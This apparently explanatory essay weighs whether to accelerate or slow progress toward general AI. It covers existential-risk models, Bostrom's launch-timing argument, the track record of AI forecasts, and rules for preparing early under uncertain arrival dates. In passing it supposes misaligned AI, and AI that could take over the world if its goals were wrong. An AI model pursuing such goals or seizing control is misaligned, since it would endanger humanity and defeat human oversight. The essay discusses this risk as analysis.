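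It is less clear whether faster progress would make AI systems themselves safer. Researchers could use a pause to study existing models, but they can't test a system that nobody has built. Other arguments raised in the discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft favour going slowly. The computer scientist Wei Dai has argued that safe general AI is harder to build than the unsafe kind and receives less effort. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that work on unsafe AI is easier to divide among many people and benefits more from extra computing power. If they are right, fast growth helps the dangerous projects more, even if safety research speeds up too. Another participant replied that safety depends on the effort people put into it, and that a poor, reckless world might waste the extra time.

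*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a report on whether to accelerate science, puts the chance that faster science reduces existential risk at about 50:50. Its author distrusts models that extrapolate far beyond historical experience, and recommends treating faster science and protection from new technology as separate goals. That is reasonable for science in general but harder to do for general AI, because the same invention would both speed up progress and create much of the risk.

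### Dangers that never end

The case for hurrying through a dangerous period assumes that a safe one follows. People who believe in a "time of perils" think humanity faces high risk now but will face very little later. David Thorstad doubts this. According to Harris's *Summary* (2023) of his paper *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers three reasons to expect the danger to end and finds none convincing.

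One argument for expecting the risk to fall is that people will become wise enough to handle their power, but nobody has explained precisely how this would make the risk very small. Another is that people will settle other planets, which might help against an asteroid but probably not against bioterrorism or a misaligned AI. Thorstad thinks a third argument, the Kuznets curve, is the best. But he objects that danger in Aschenbrenner's earlier model depends on how much people consume, whereas the worst risks probably come from technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model, in which danger rises with technology, answers this objection.

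His other objections to the curve still apply. Societies may not choose the best policy, and spending more on safety may not be enough. Someone could also misuse a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth to send one towards it.

If Thorstad is right, faster progress can't secure humanity's long-term survival, but it may still change how long humanity lasts. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy when the danger never fades. For instance, a world that stays at a hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year lasts 1,000 years on average. If faster progress quickly takes it to a permanent rate of 1 per cent, it lasts about 100 years.

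Thorstad's paper leaves AI almost entirely to a footnote, which says the questions are too difficult to address in passing. In the comments on Harris's summary, one reader complained that general AI is the main reason people expect the time of perils to end. Wei Dai added that a civilisation that had already discovered nearly everything could guard against every known danger without being surprised by new inventions. Another commenter, titotal, calculated the effect of a smaller improvement. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, humanity can expect about four more centuries, and an AI that permanently halved the risk would raise that to nine. This gain is large but far short of the millions of years that some advocates of reducing existential risk have in mind.

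### Bringing the end forward

Speeding up progress may not make life better, even if progress itself always does. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), published by Forethought, Ord asks what would happen if every kind of progress moved forward by a year and stayed a year ahead. The effect depends on what eventually ends humanity.

Suppose that humanity has ten years left and that the quality of life rises by one point a year, from 1 in the first year to 10 in the last. If progress jumps ahead by a year, people skip the year worth 1. If the end comes on a fixed date, for instance because of an asteroid, they gain a final year worth 11, so the total rises by 10. If the end comes from an invention that always proves fatal, the invention also arrives a year earlier, so people live only through the years worth 2 to 10 and the total falls by 1.

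Dangers that come at a fixed date are probably less important here than dangers that come from inventions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes have less than a one in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year, far below most estimates of the danger from technology. However, Ord's two cases leave out much of what the economic model describes. He counts nuclear war among the endings that progress would bring forward, but if nuclear war is about equally likely in every year until better technology or institutions prevent it, speeding up progress by a year would remove a year of that danger. Ord suggests modelling risks that change over time as a next step.

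For AI, Ord's example of a fatal invention is like transition risk with ζ at 1. Reaching general AI sooner wouldn't make it more likely to kill everyone, but if it did, it would do so sooner. Ord stresses that he isn't arguing against progress or for stagnation. His argument also applies only when everything advances together. If AI advanced laboratory research by ten years and lawmaking by one, the effect could be much worse than in his example, or better if the research was mainly on protection.

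### Wealth, long lives and extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk the benefits of AI would justify. In his model, society decides how long to keep using an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that this makes ζ equal to 1, meaning that each doubling of technology has the same risk however long it takes. The important decision is therefore when to stop. Any extra danger from haste would have to be added to the model separately.

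*AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay that itself favours faster progress, reports Jones's findings that even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction, but that people might accept more risk if AI helped them live longer. The usual formula for diminishing returns shows why. Suppose a year of life is worth 1 − 1/C, where C is consumption and a life at C = 1 is barely worth living. For a person at C = 6, a year is worth 0.83. Becoming ten times as rich would raise this to 0.98, and no amount of money could raise it above 1. This person should therefore accept at most a 15 per cent risk of death for ten times the wealth, and at most 17 per cent for infinite wealth. But if AI also doubled the person's remaining years, the limit would rise to 58 per cent.

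The calculation counts one person's interests and leaves out everyone who might live later. Those people would lose everything in an extinction, no matter how rich the present generation had hoped to become.

### People who die waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that served people well could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He considers only people alive today.

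In his simplest comparison, people can expect 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it doesn't kill them. Launching it increases their life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 exceeds 40, so any risk below 97 per cent is worth taking. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people could expect only 60 years with superintelligence, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The choice is rarely between launching AGI now and never launching it, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety improves. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) proposes that waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than the chance of dying during that year.

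Suppose that launching today has a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone and that safety work reduces the risk by a tenth each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 per cent, a gain of 2.5 per cent, and later years add less. The best time to launch depends on which deaths count as the cost of waiting:

| Danger while waiting | Yearly rate | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| An existential catastrophe from another cause | 0.1% | about 29 years |
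| Deaths among people alive today, at the actual rate | 0.76% | about 10 years |
| Deaths among people alive today, at the rate in Bostrom's model | 2.5% | about 5 months |

The last two rates differ because Bostrom's model treats a life expectancy of 40 years as a constant one-in-40 chance of dying each year. The actual toll of 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.76 per cent of the world's population a year, and most people's risk is low until they are old. His model therefore exaggerates deaths during a short delay by a factor of about three. In his analysis, the waits also become longer if people are reluctant to gamble with their lives, and shorter if life after superintelligence is much better than life now.

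Bostrom assumes in his models that safety improves with time, which puts him closer to the calendar side of the disagreement about speed. He can still favour an early launch because he counts the people who die in the meantime. Someone who cares mainly about future generations could accept all his assumptions about safety and wait decades longer. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a forum, Bostrom said he had set that perspective aside to keep the paper from growing even longer. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

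Bostrom's practical advice is more cautious than one might expect from the 97 per cent figure. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of general AI, because they can then test the real thing instead of guessing from weaker models. The largest gains might come within weeks or months, with further rapid progress for about a year. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause should be longer if the system keeps failing safety tests.

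He also lists ways a pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Research might move to military programmes or less careful countries. If chips kept improving during the pause, progress afterwards could be more abrupt than it would have been without one. The plan also requires developers to recognise that they have reached the harbour and stop there, even if a competitor is only a few weeks behind.

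## Have people underestimated AI, or overestimated it?

A plan to pause just before general AI works only if people can tell roughly when it is coming, and they have a poor record of judging that. For decades, the best-known mistakes about AI were unfulfilled promises. Since about 2020, AI has more often improved faster than forecasters expected. Premise 3, that people may be underestimating general AI and that nobody can rule out its early arrival, draws on the recent mistakes, but the older ones are relevant too.

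### From fifty years to five

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, asks them when general AI will arrive. In 2020 the average answer was about 50 years, and within five years it had fallen to about five years. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, users then pushed the date back by about two years in the year to February 2026. At that point they gave a 50 per cent chance of general AI by 2033.

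The fall is less informative than it looks. Metaculus's definition requires skill with robots but not the ability to work alone on long projects, so an AI could meet it without being able to do most office jobs. The site also attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that an average can move because different people are answering, even if nobody has changed their mind.

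Surveys of researchers avoid some of these problems. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) reviews the early surveys, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports one from 2019. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), led by Katja Grace, compares results from 2022 and 2023. The surveys define human-level AI in slightly different ways.

| Year of survey | When respondents expected human-level AI |
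|---|---|
| 1973 | most said in 50 years or more |
| 2012–13 | 50% chance by 2040 |
| 2019 | 50% chance by 2060 |
| 2022 | 50% chance by 2060 |
| 2023 | 50% chance by 2047 |

Most of the 1973 respondents have been right so far. Before 2022, researchers' predicted dates were, if anything, getting later. People who answered in both 2016 and 2019 moved theirs from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. After ChatGPT came out, the predicted date moved 13 years earlier between one survey and the next. In 2022, researchers expected AI to write simple Python programs in about 2027. A year later they said 2025, although AI could arguably do it already.

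The exact dates are not very reliable. In 2023, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but only a 20 per cent chance that it could automate every occupation by 2079. Since occupations consist of tasks, those answers are hard to reconcile. The shift towards earlier dates between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is better evidence, because Grace's team used the same definition both times.

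Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, noticed that sceptics' timelines had shortened too. Before ChatGPT, people with "short" timelines thought general AI might be 10 to 20 years away, while people with "long" timelines saw no sign of it arriving in the next 30. Now, as Ord recounts in his work for Forethought, many people with long timelines say 10 or 20 years. Ege Erdil, a well-known example, gives 2045 as his median estimate for when all remote work will be automated.

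Experts outside this debate give later dates. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, introduced a panel of 339 experts who make monthly forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their views from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists. If that happens, the median expert thought it equally likely to come before or after 2050. Once the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't happen is included, the overall chance reaches one half only in about 2058. But the panel's definition is strict, since the AI must outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost.

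### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts for 2050 can't be scored yet, but some shorter-term ones can. In 2022, 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) took part in a forecasting tournament on existential risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6 per cent chance and superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Language models also scored higher than expected on three benchmarks. Across these four questions, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25 per cent, and superforecasters about 10 per cent.

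If the four results were independent, the experts' probabilities would imply a one-in-500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about one in 32,000. But they weren't independent, because the same improvement in language models contributed to all of them. Anyone who failed to foresee that improvement would probably get all four wrong, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four.

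The same forecasters were far too optimistic about climate technology. In 2024, machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. So they weren't cautious about technology in general. The AI questions were about test scores, while carbon capture depends on financing and building plants.

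People who followed AI closely were better at predicting its progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people. Most of them had some experience in AI and expected human-level AI by 2030 or soon after.

| What they predicted for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
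| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

People's predictions were roughly right about the benchmarks, with errors in both directions. Their revenue predictions were much less accurate, partly because of an outdated starting figure in the survey.

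The expert panel is already on course to have underestimated progress in 2026. When its spring survey opened, the best model could complete software tasks of up to 1.5 hours with an 80 per cent success rate, and the median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by December. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, so more than four-fifths of the expected increase had already happened.

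### Radiologists and robotaxis

In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they were still nowhere near it.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. The forecast failed, although AI did become good at finding many diseases on scans. Radiologists also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis, and in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in the specialty. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and was thinking only of image analysis.

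Carmakers made similar promises about driverless cars, which arrived years late and still can't go everywhere a human driver can. In 2016, Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021. In 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither happened. In November 2026, *Fortune* reported that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, but that the company had paused driverless freeway rides across the country after several cars entered a construction closure.

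People still make forecasts that are too bold. *2025 in AI predictions* records a forecast that AI would score 75 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, by the end of 2025. The best score was 37.2 per cent. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and that date hasn't passed yet. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the prediction about a 6 per cent chance of coming true.

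People may be this optimistic because they hope to live to see the future they describe. In 1993, Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. The dates they predicted tended to fall around their own seventieth birthdays. Kevin Kelly turned this into the Maes–Garreau law, under which people predict that wonderful technologies will arrive at the latest date they can expect to see them.

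The evidence for the law is anecdotal. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for the pattern in 95 predictions about AI and found that the predicted dates were spread widely before and after the predictors' expected deaths. The law would also explain little about why today's predicted dates are so early, since a 35-year-old who predicts general AI by 2030 could hope to see it even if it came decades later. Money is a more plausible source of bias. As 80,000 Hours notes, the heads of AI companies have an incentive to make their work sound impressive, though they have also been among the most accurate about recent progress.

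### The moving dates of *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within about three years. According to Ord, 2027 had once been the median estimate of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario, but by the time they wrote it, the year was more of an illustrative early case. Many newspapers nevertheless treated it as a prediction.

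Their dates then got later. *The Guardian* reported that a "leading AI expert" had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said that this and other articles contained substantial errors, but Kokotajlo's dates had moved. By early 2026, his median was late 2029 for an automated coder, meaning AI so good at programming that a company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than give it up.

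In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought that date forward to mid-2028, which weakened the case that the fears were exaggerated. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at about 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. Such grades depend on the details of the comparison. The group's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that time horizons had grown at 66 per cent of the pace in the graph it first published, but at 104 per cent of the pace in a version that corrected an error.

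The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. Their main evidence was METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4 per cent.

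This doesn't show that 2027 is right, because METR's estimate was rough and Lifland and colleagues haven't worked out why their model failed. But they were badly surprised even though they had published their assumptions, checked them against events and revised them every few months. People who follow the subject less closely have little reason to be confident about a date.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

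In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event short of general AI itself would make everyone agree that it was near. He began with an experiment from 1968 in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of the students who were alone responded, but only a tenth did when they sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky thought a fire alarm works mainly because everyone who hears it knows that the others know about the fire too, so nobody has to fear looking foolish. Smoke under a door may be better evidence of fire, but people can still argue about whether there is one.

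He expected every sign of general AI to be ambiguous, like the smoke. When a machine does something impressive, people can always conclude that the task was easier than it looked, as many did after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. Researchers will also keep finding their work difficult, because companies pay them to do what is still hard with current tools. And progress depends on the people who know most, so everyone else may think a breakthrough is decades away when one group has nearly finished.

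Experts have sometimes been wrong about their own work. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. He directed the first one in 1942.

These cases show that a technology can seem remote to an expert just before it arrives. They don't show that technologies that seem remote are usually close. People have also made the opposite mistake, expecting fusion power within a few decades since the 1950s. In Fermi's case, some preparation began while the experts still disagreed. His colleague Leo Szilard had patented the idea of a chain reaction in 1934, and in 1939 he helped persuade Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt.

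Yudkowsky has been right about the disagreement. In February 2026, an article in *Nature* argued that existing AI already counts as general AI. A few months later, the expert panel put its midpoint at 2050. In November, Croxton reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year.

Yudkowsky was less right about people's reluctance to speak. He thought it might not become respectable to say that general AI was 10 or 15 years away until very shortly before the end. But in 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and Britain and the United States set up institutes to test AI models. ChatGPT seems to have been a partial alarm, since it made the worry respectable without settling the date. If general AI comes in 2027, Yudkowsky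 can say that this was very late, but if it comes in 2045, people will have had more than twenty years' notice.

### What past surprises justify

Forecasters have underestimated AI before, but that is a reason to expect general AI sooner than they now predict only if they haven't already corrected for the error. By 2025, Metaculus users had moved their average forecast 45 years closer in about five years, leaving general AI five years away. At that rate, the remaining five years would have disappeared in about seven months, but the forecast date moved later instead.

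A correction is therefore justified only for forecasters who still err in the same direction. The 421 people in the 2025 survey overestimated some benchmark results and underestimated others, so there is no obvious reason to adjust their benchmark forecasts. The expert panel may still be too cautious. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports low median forecasts for AI benchmarks, even though the institute had already published evidence of earlier underestimates. In the 2022 tournament, extending current trends beat most individual forecasters, which suggests that the panel would do better to start from the trend than to subtract a few years from its guesses.

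Even a well-justified correction to benchmark forecasts may not apply to forecasts of general AI. Epoch AI points out that Erdil and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, disagree more about what benchmark scores mean than about how fast they will rise. A good record of predicting benchmarks also doesn't yet show whose long-term view to trust. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 predicted the next year about as well as people who expected it later. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about existential risk.

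Effects on the world are even harder to predict from scores. *AI 2027* was nearly right about the automation of coding in early 2026, but it also predicted that China would bring its AI projects together under the state by the middle of the year, which apparently hasn't happened. In 2025, AI companies earned far more than forecasters expected, and the public worried about AI far less than forecasters expected. Someone who predicted in 2016 exactly how well AI would read scans could still have been wrong about what would happen to radiologists' jobs.

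How much this gap matters depends on the danger. If AI reaches a test score a few years earlier than forecast, that may make little difference to when it replaces most radiologists, because hospitals adopt technology slowly. But an AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals. If AI can do that research earlier than forecast, its first effects may come earlier by nearly as much.

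## How should uncertainty about the arrival date count?

Forecasts of general AI range from next year to the next century, and many individual forecasters give ranges nearly as wide. In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord gives a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI will arrive within three years and a 10 per cent chance that it will take more than a hundred, with a median of 2038. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. The distribution Ord reproduces for Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI early, also spans decades. It runs from 2027 to some time after 2050, with a 10 per cent chance on either side and a median of 2030. Kokotajlo is forecasting AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

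Some of these views have since changed. In November, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, gave such AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Later that month, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Ege Erdil put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo put it above 50 per cent (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

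The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel expects general AI much later. The median expert gives it an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The last row of the table multiplies conditional chances like these by 80 per cent.

| Forecast | Event | Chances |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over the world and doubles the rate of progress | 10% by 2029, 50% by 2038, 90% by about 2126 |
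| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2030, 90% some time after 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Much the same, without a deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | AI more competent than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that general AI exists | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 |

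### Why a single year misleads

Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27 per cent chance that the AI he described would exist by then. His median was about four years away, with a 10 per cent chance of less than one year and a 10 per cent chance of more than 25. Ord points out that most people who hear "four years" will think of a range from three to five. By American presidential term, the chances were 28 per cent for the current term, 35 per cent for the next, 13 per cent for the one after that and 24 per cent for all later ones. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have had a 65 per cent chance of planning for the wrong one.

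Giving a single year as the forecast also makes people seem to disagree more than they do. If one person warns that AI could transform the world within a few years and another replies that 10 to 20 years is more likely, both can be right, because the first is claiming only that early arrival is possible. Both statements are true of Ord's distribution, which Forethought published partly to make this point.

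*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives August forecasts from three members of the AI Futures Project for when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Each forecaster gave this a 10 per cent chance of happening by a date in the first half of 2027. Their medians were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030, and the dates by which they were 90 per cent sure it would have happened were April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. They hardly disagreed about how early it could happen, which is what someone needs to know to prepare for an early arrival.

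A full distribution is hard to explain in conversation. In the online discussion of Ord's essay, one reader said that friends seemed to find a range such as 2030 to 2040 vague and unhelpful. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI's arrival before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This is nearly as short as a date and much harder to misunderstand. But Ord's wording doesn't describe the expert panel, whose median member gave AI only about a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2039.

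### The mayor and the volcano

One of the two mistakes Ord warns policymakers against is treating uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible date they prefer. He compares policymakers who do this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year, but carries on as usual because experts also find it credible that it won't erupt.

The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty goes away. In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that it probably won't go away until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left. Better measurements would help less than we might hope, because nobody knows what score on any test corresponds to general AI. For example, Kokotajlo had estimated that an AI would need a time horizon of three years to replace human programmers. In April, the AI Futures Project reported that he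 had cut this to one year because a new model had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months, even if the measured trend stays the same.

### Warning time and preparation time

Warning time is the time between clear evidence that general AI is near and its arrival. Preparation time is how long people need to build the safeguards, expertise or institutions that general AI would require. Someone who waits for clear evidence before preparing will be ready only if the warning time is at least as long as the preparation time.

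Preparation time depends on the task. The mayor's staff can write an evacuation plan in a few weeks, but earthworks to divert the lava would take years. Ord thinks a town in that position should do both, since the volcano could erupt within a year or later.

Warning time is harder to estimate, and little can be inferred about it from a forecast of the arrival date. General AI could arrive in 2050 after 15 years of unmistakable signs, or after only one year of them. Events in 2026 suggest that clear evidence may come late. Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for AI that automates research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Even with extensive private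 data, they could not reach a firmer conclusion about the threshold. They published the review almost four months after 15 July, which is about as long as METR's time horizons now take to double.

Well-informed people can also change their minds quickly. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. After three months of rethinking, he expects it by 2030 at the latest, and possibly in 2027. If his new estimate is right, a plan based on his earlier one would leave only about half the expected time to prepare.

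Delaying work on a safeguard makes it less likely to be ready in time, even if no warning ever comes. Suppose that a safeguard would be ready by the end of the current presidential term if work started now. On Kokotajlo's early-2026 figures, it would have a 72 per cent chance of being in time. If the work slipped by one term, the chance would fall to 37 per cent.

### A rule for starting early

Preparing for general AI now, instead of waiting for clear evidence, saves q × r × D on average. Here q is the chance that the warning time is shorter than the time needed to prepare, D is the average loss if general AI arrives and nobody has prepared, and r is the share of that loss that early work would prevent. People who wait lose r × D if the warning is too short, but lose nothing if it is long enough, because they can do the same work later.

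Starting now also has an extra cost, k, which includes work that people have to redo because the technology turned out differently. Starting now beats waiting when

q × r × D > k

The table shows three cases in which D is 100 and k is 1. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates, and the units are arbitrary.

| Chance of starting too late (q) | Share of loss prevented (r) | Average saving | Better choice |
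|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | wait |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | start now |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.4 | wait |

In the last case the early work is badly aimed, perhaps because it protects against a kind of AI that nobody builds. If r is 0.1, starting now is worthwhile whenever q is above 10 per cent. If r is 0.02, q has to be above 50 per cent. A fivefold error in r therefore matters as much as a fivefold error in q, although people argue far more about dates than about whether a given safeguard would work.

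We can also use the rule to tell when a disagreement about dates doesn't matter. Suppose waiting to start a project would fail only if AI surpassed every human expert before 2029. Erdil would put q at about 0.2, and Kokotajlo would put it above 0.5. If r is 0.1, both should start. This fits Patel's report that the two agreed in their conversation that the world needs a sensible plan in either case. But if a third person put q at 0.05, whether to start would depend on who was right.

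Very early arrival may not be a reason to start a slow project. If general AI comes next year, a five-year project that starts today will be only about one-fifth finished, and a fifth of a treaty or a sea wall may be worth nothing. This prospect therefore raises q, but for slow projects it also lowers r.

### Counting the evidence once

Rapid AI progress shortens the time between a clear sign and the arrival of general AI, which raises q unless AI speeds up preparation just as much. Rapid change after the arrival leaves people less time to correct mistakes, which raises D. If a faster pace doubled q from 0.1 to 0.2 and D from 100 to 200, the average saving would rise from 1 to 4, which would be enough to settle a choice that had been even.

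That multiplication is justified only if there is separate evidence for each increase. The rapid growth of AI's time horizon is evidence about q, but not about how quickly laboratories, companies and armies would change once general AI existed, so using it to raise D as well would count the same fact twice.

Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's report on Anthropic is evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but not that an AI excellent at such research would soon surpass experts in every other field. That might require data from outside AI research that takes a long time to collect. People who expect general AI late usually doubt that last step, so the report gives them little reason to change their minds about it.

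Forecasts can also share a source. Both Lifland and colleagues and Patel rely on METR's report, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many other people who reconsidered their timelines in response to it. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had studied different data. Similarly, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes past underestimates, but someone whose forecast already allows for them should not also add a margin to q.

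### Preparing for early arrival or late arrival

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival, which means devoting more effort to that case than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little. But he suspects that many people already working on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are in effect betting on an early date.

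The best argument for concentrating on early arrival is that few people are preparing for general AI now. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that it comes within five years and an 80 per cent chance that it comes later. If an extra year of work achieves five times as much in the early case, because few other people would have contributed by then, work aimed at early arrival is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1 and work aimed at late arrival is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If it achieves only three times as much, work aimed at early arrival is worth 0.6, which is less than the value of work aimed at late arrival. This multiple would also fall as more people prepared for early arrival, so even those who accept the argument shouldn't all concentrate on early arrival.

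One reader of Ord's essay replied that most people in the field should focus on early arrival. The reader gave a 25 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and a 50 per cent chance within five. The reader also thought that people can target their work better if AI arrives early, because less will have changed by then, that early arrival is more dangerous, and that work done for an early date usually remains useful if AI comes late. Another reader doubted the last claim, because AI companies use the belief that AI is coming soon to justify building it faster. A third complained that the field does too little to delay AI, since safety research is less likely to succeed in time if AI arrives early.

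One argument for also preparing for late arrival is that the world may change a lot before then. Ord's essay for Forethought considers 2035, nine years after he wrote it. Nine years before he wrote it, large language models did not exist. By 2035, other companies may lead the field, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI policy. A plan that depends on the current American president or today's leading company would probably be useless by then, while proposals that seem politically impossible now might be popular.

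Some of the most valuable work also takes years to show results. In 2009, Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income to charity. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and he estimates that together they have had thousands of times the effect he would have had alone. When he began *The Precipice*, his book about existential risk, he worried that general AI might arrive too soon for it to matter, but he is now glad he wrote it.

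A book takes about five years to have a real effect, and Ord gives about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time. A new book therefore keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would have without a deadline, so it beats a quick project if it would otherwise be more than 1.25 times as valuable. For a reader who sees a 50 per cent chance that AI research will be automated within five years, the book would have to be more than twice as valuable. Neither figure includes the extra value of early work while help is scarce, which Ord accepts is sometimes the larger effect. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after accounting for these effects.

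Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes that the crucial events will come after 2027, or if it assumes they will come in 2027 and has no fallback. Few individual projects can avoid both faults, but a group of projects can. Ord recommends that people specialise, so that those who can achieve something this year do that, and those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years do that instead.

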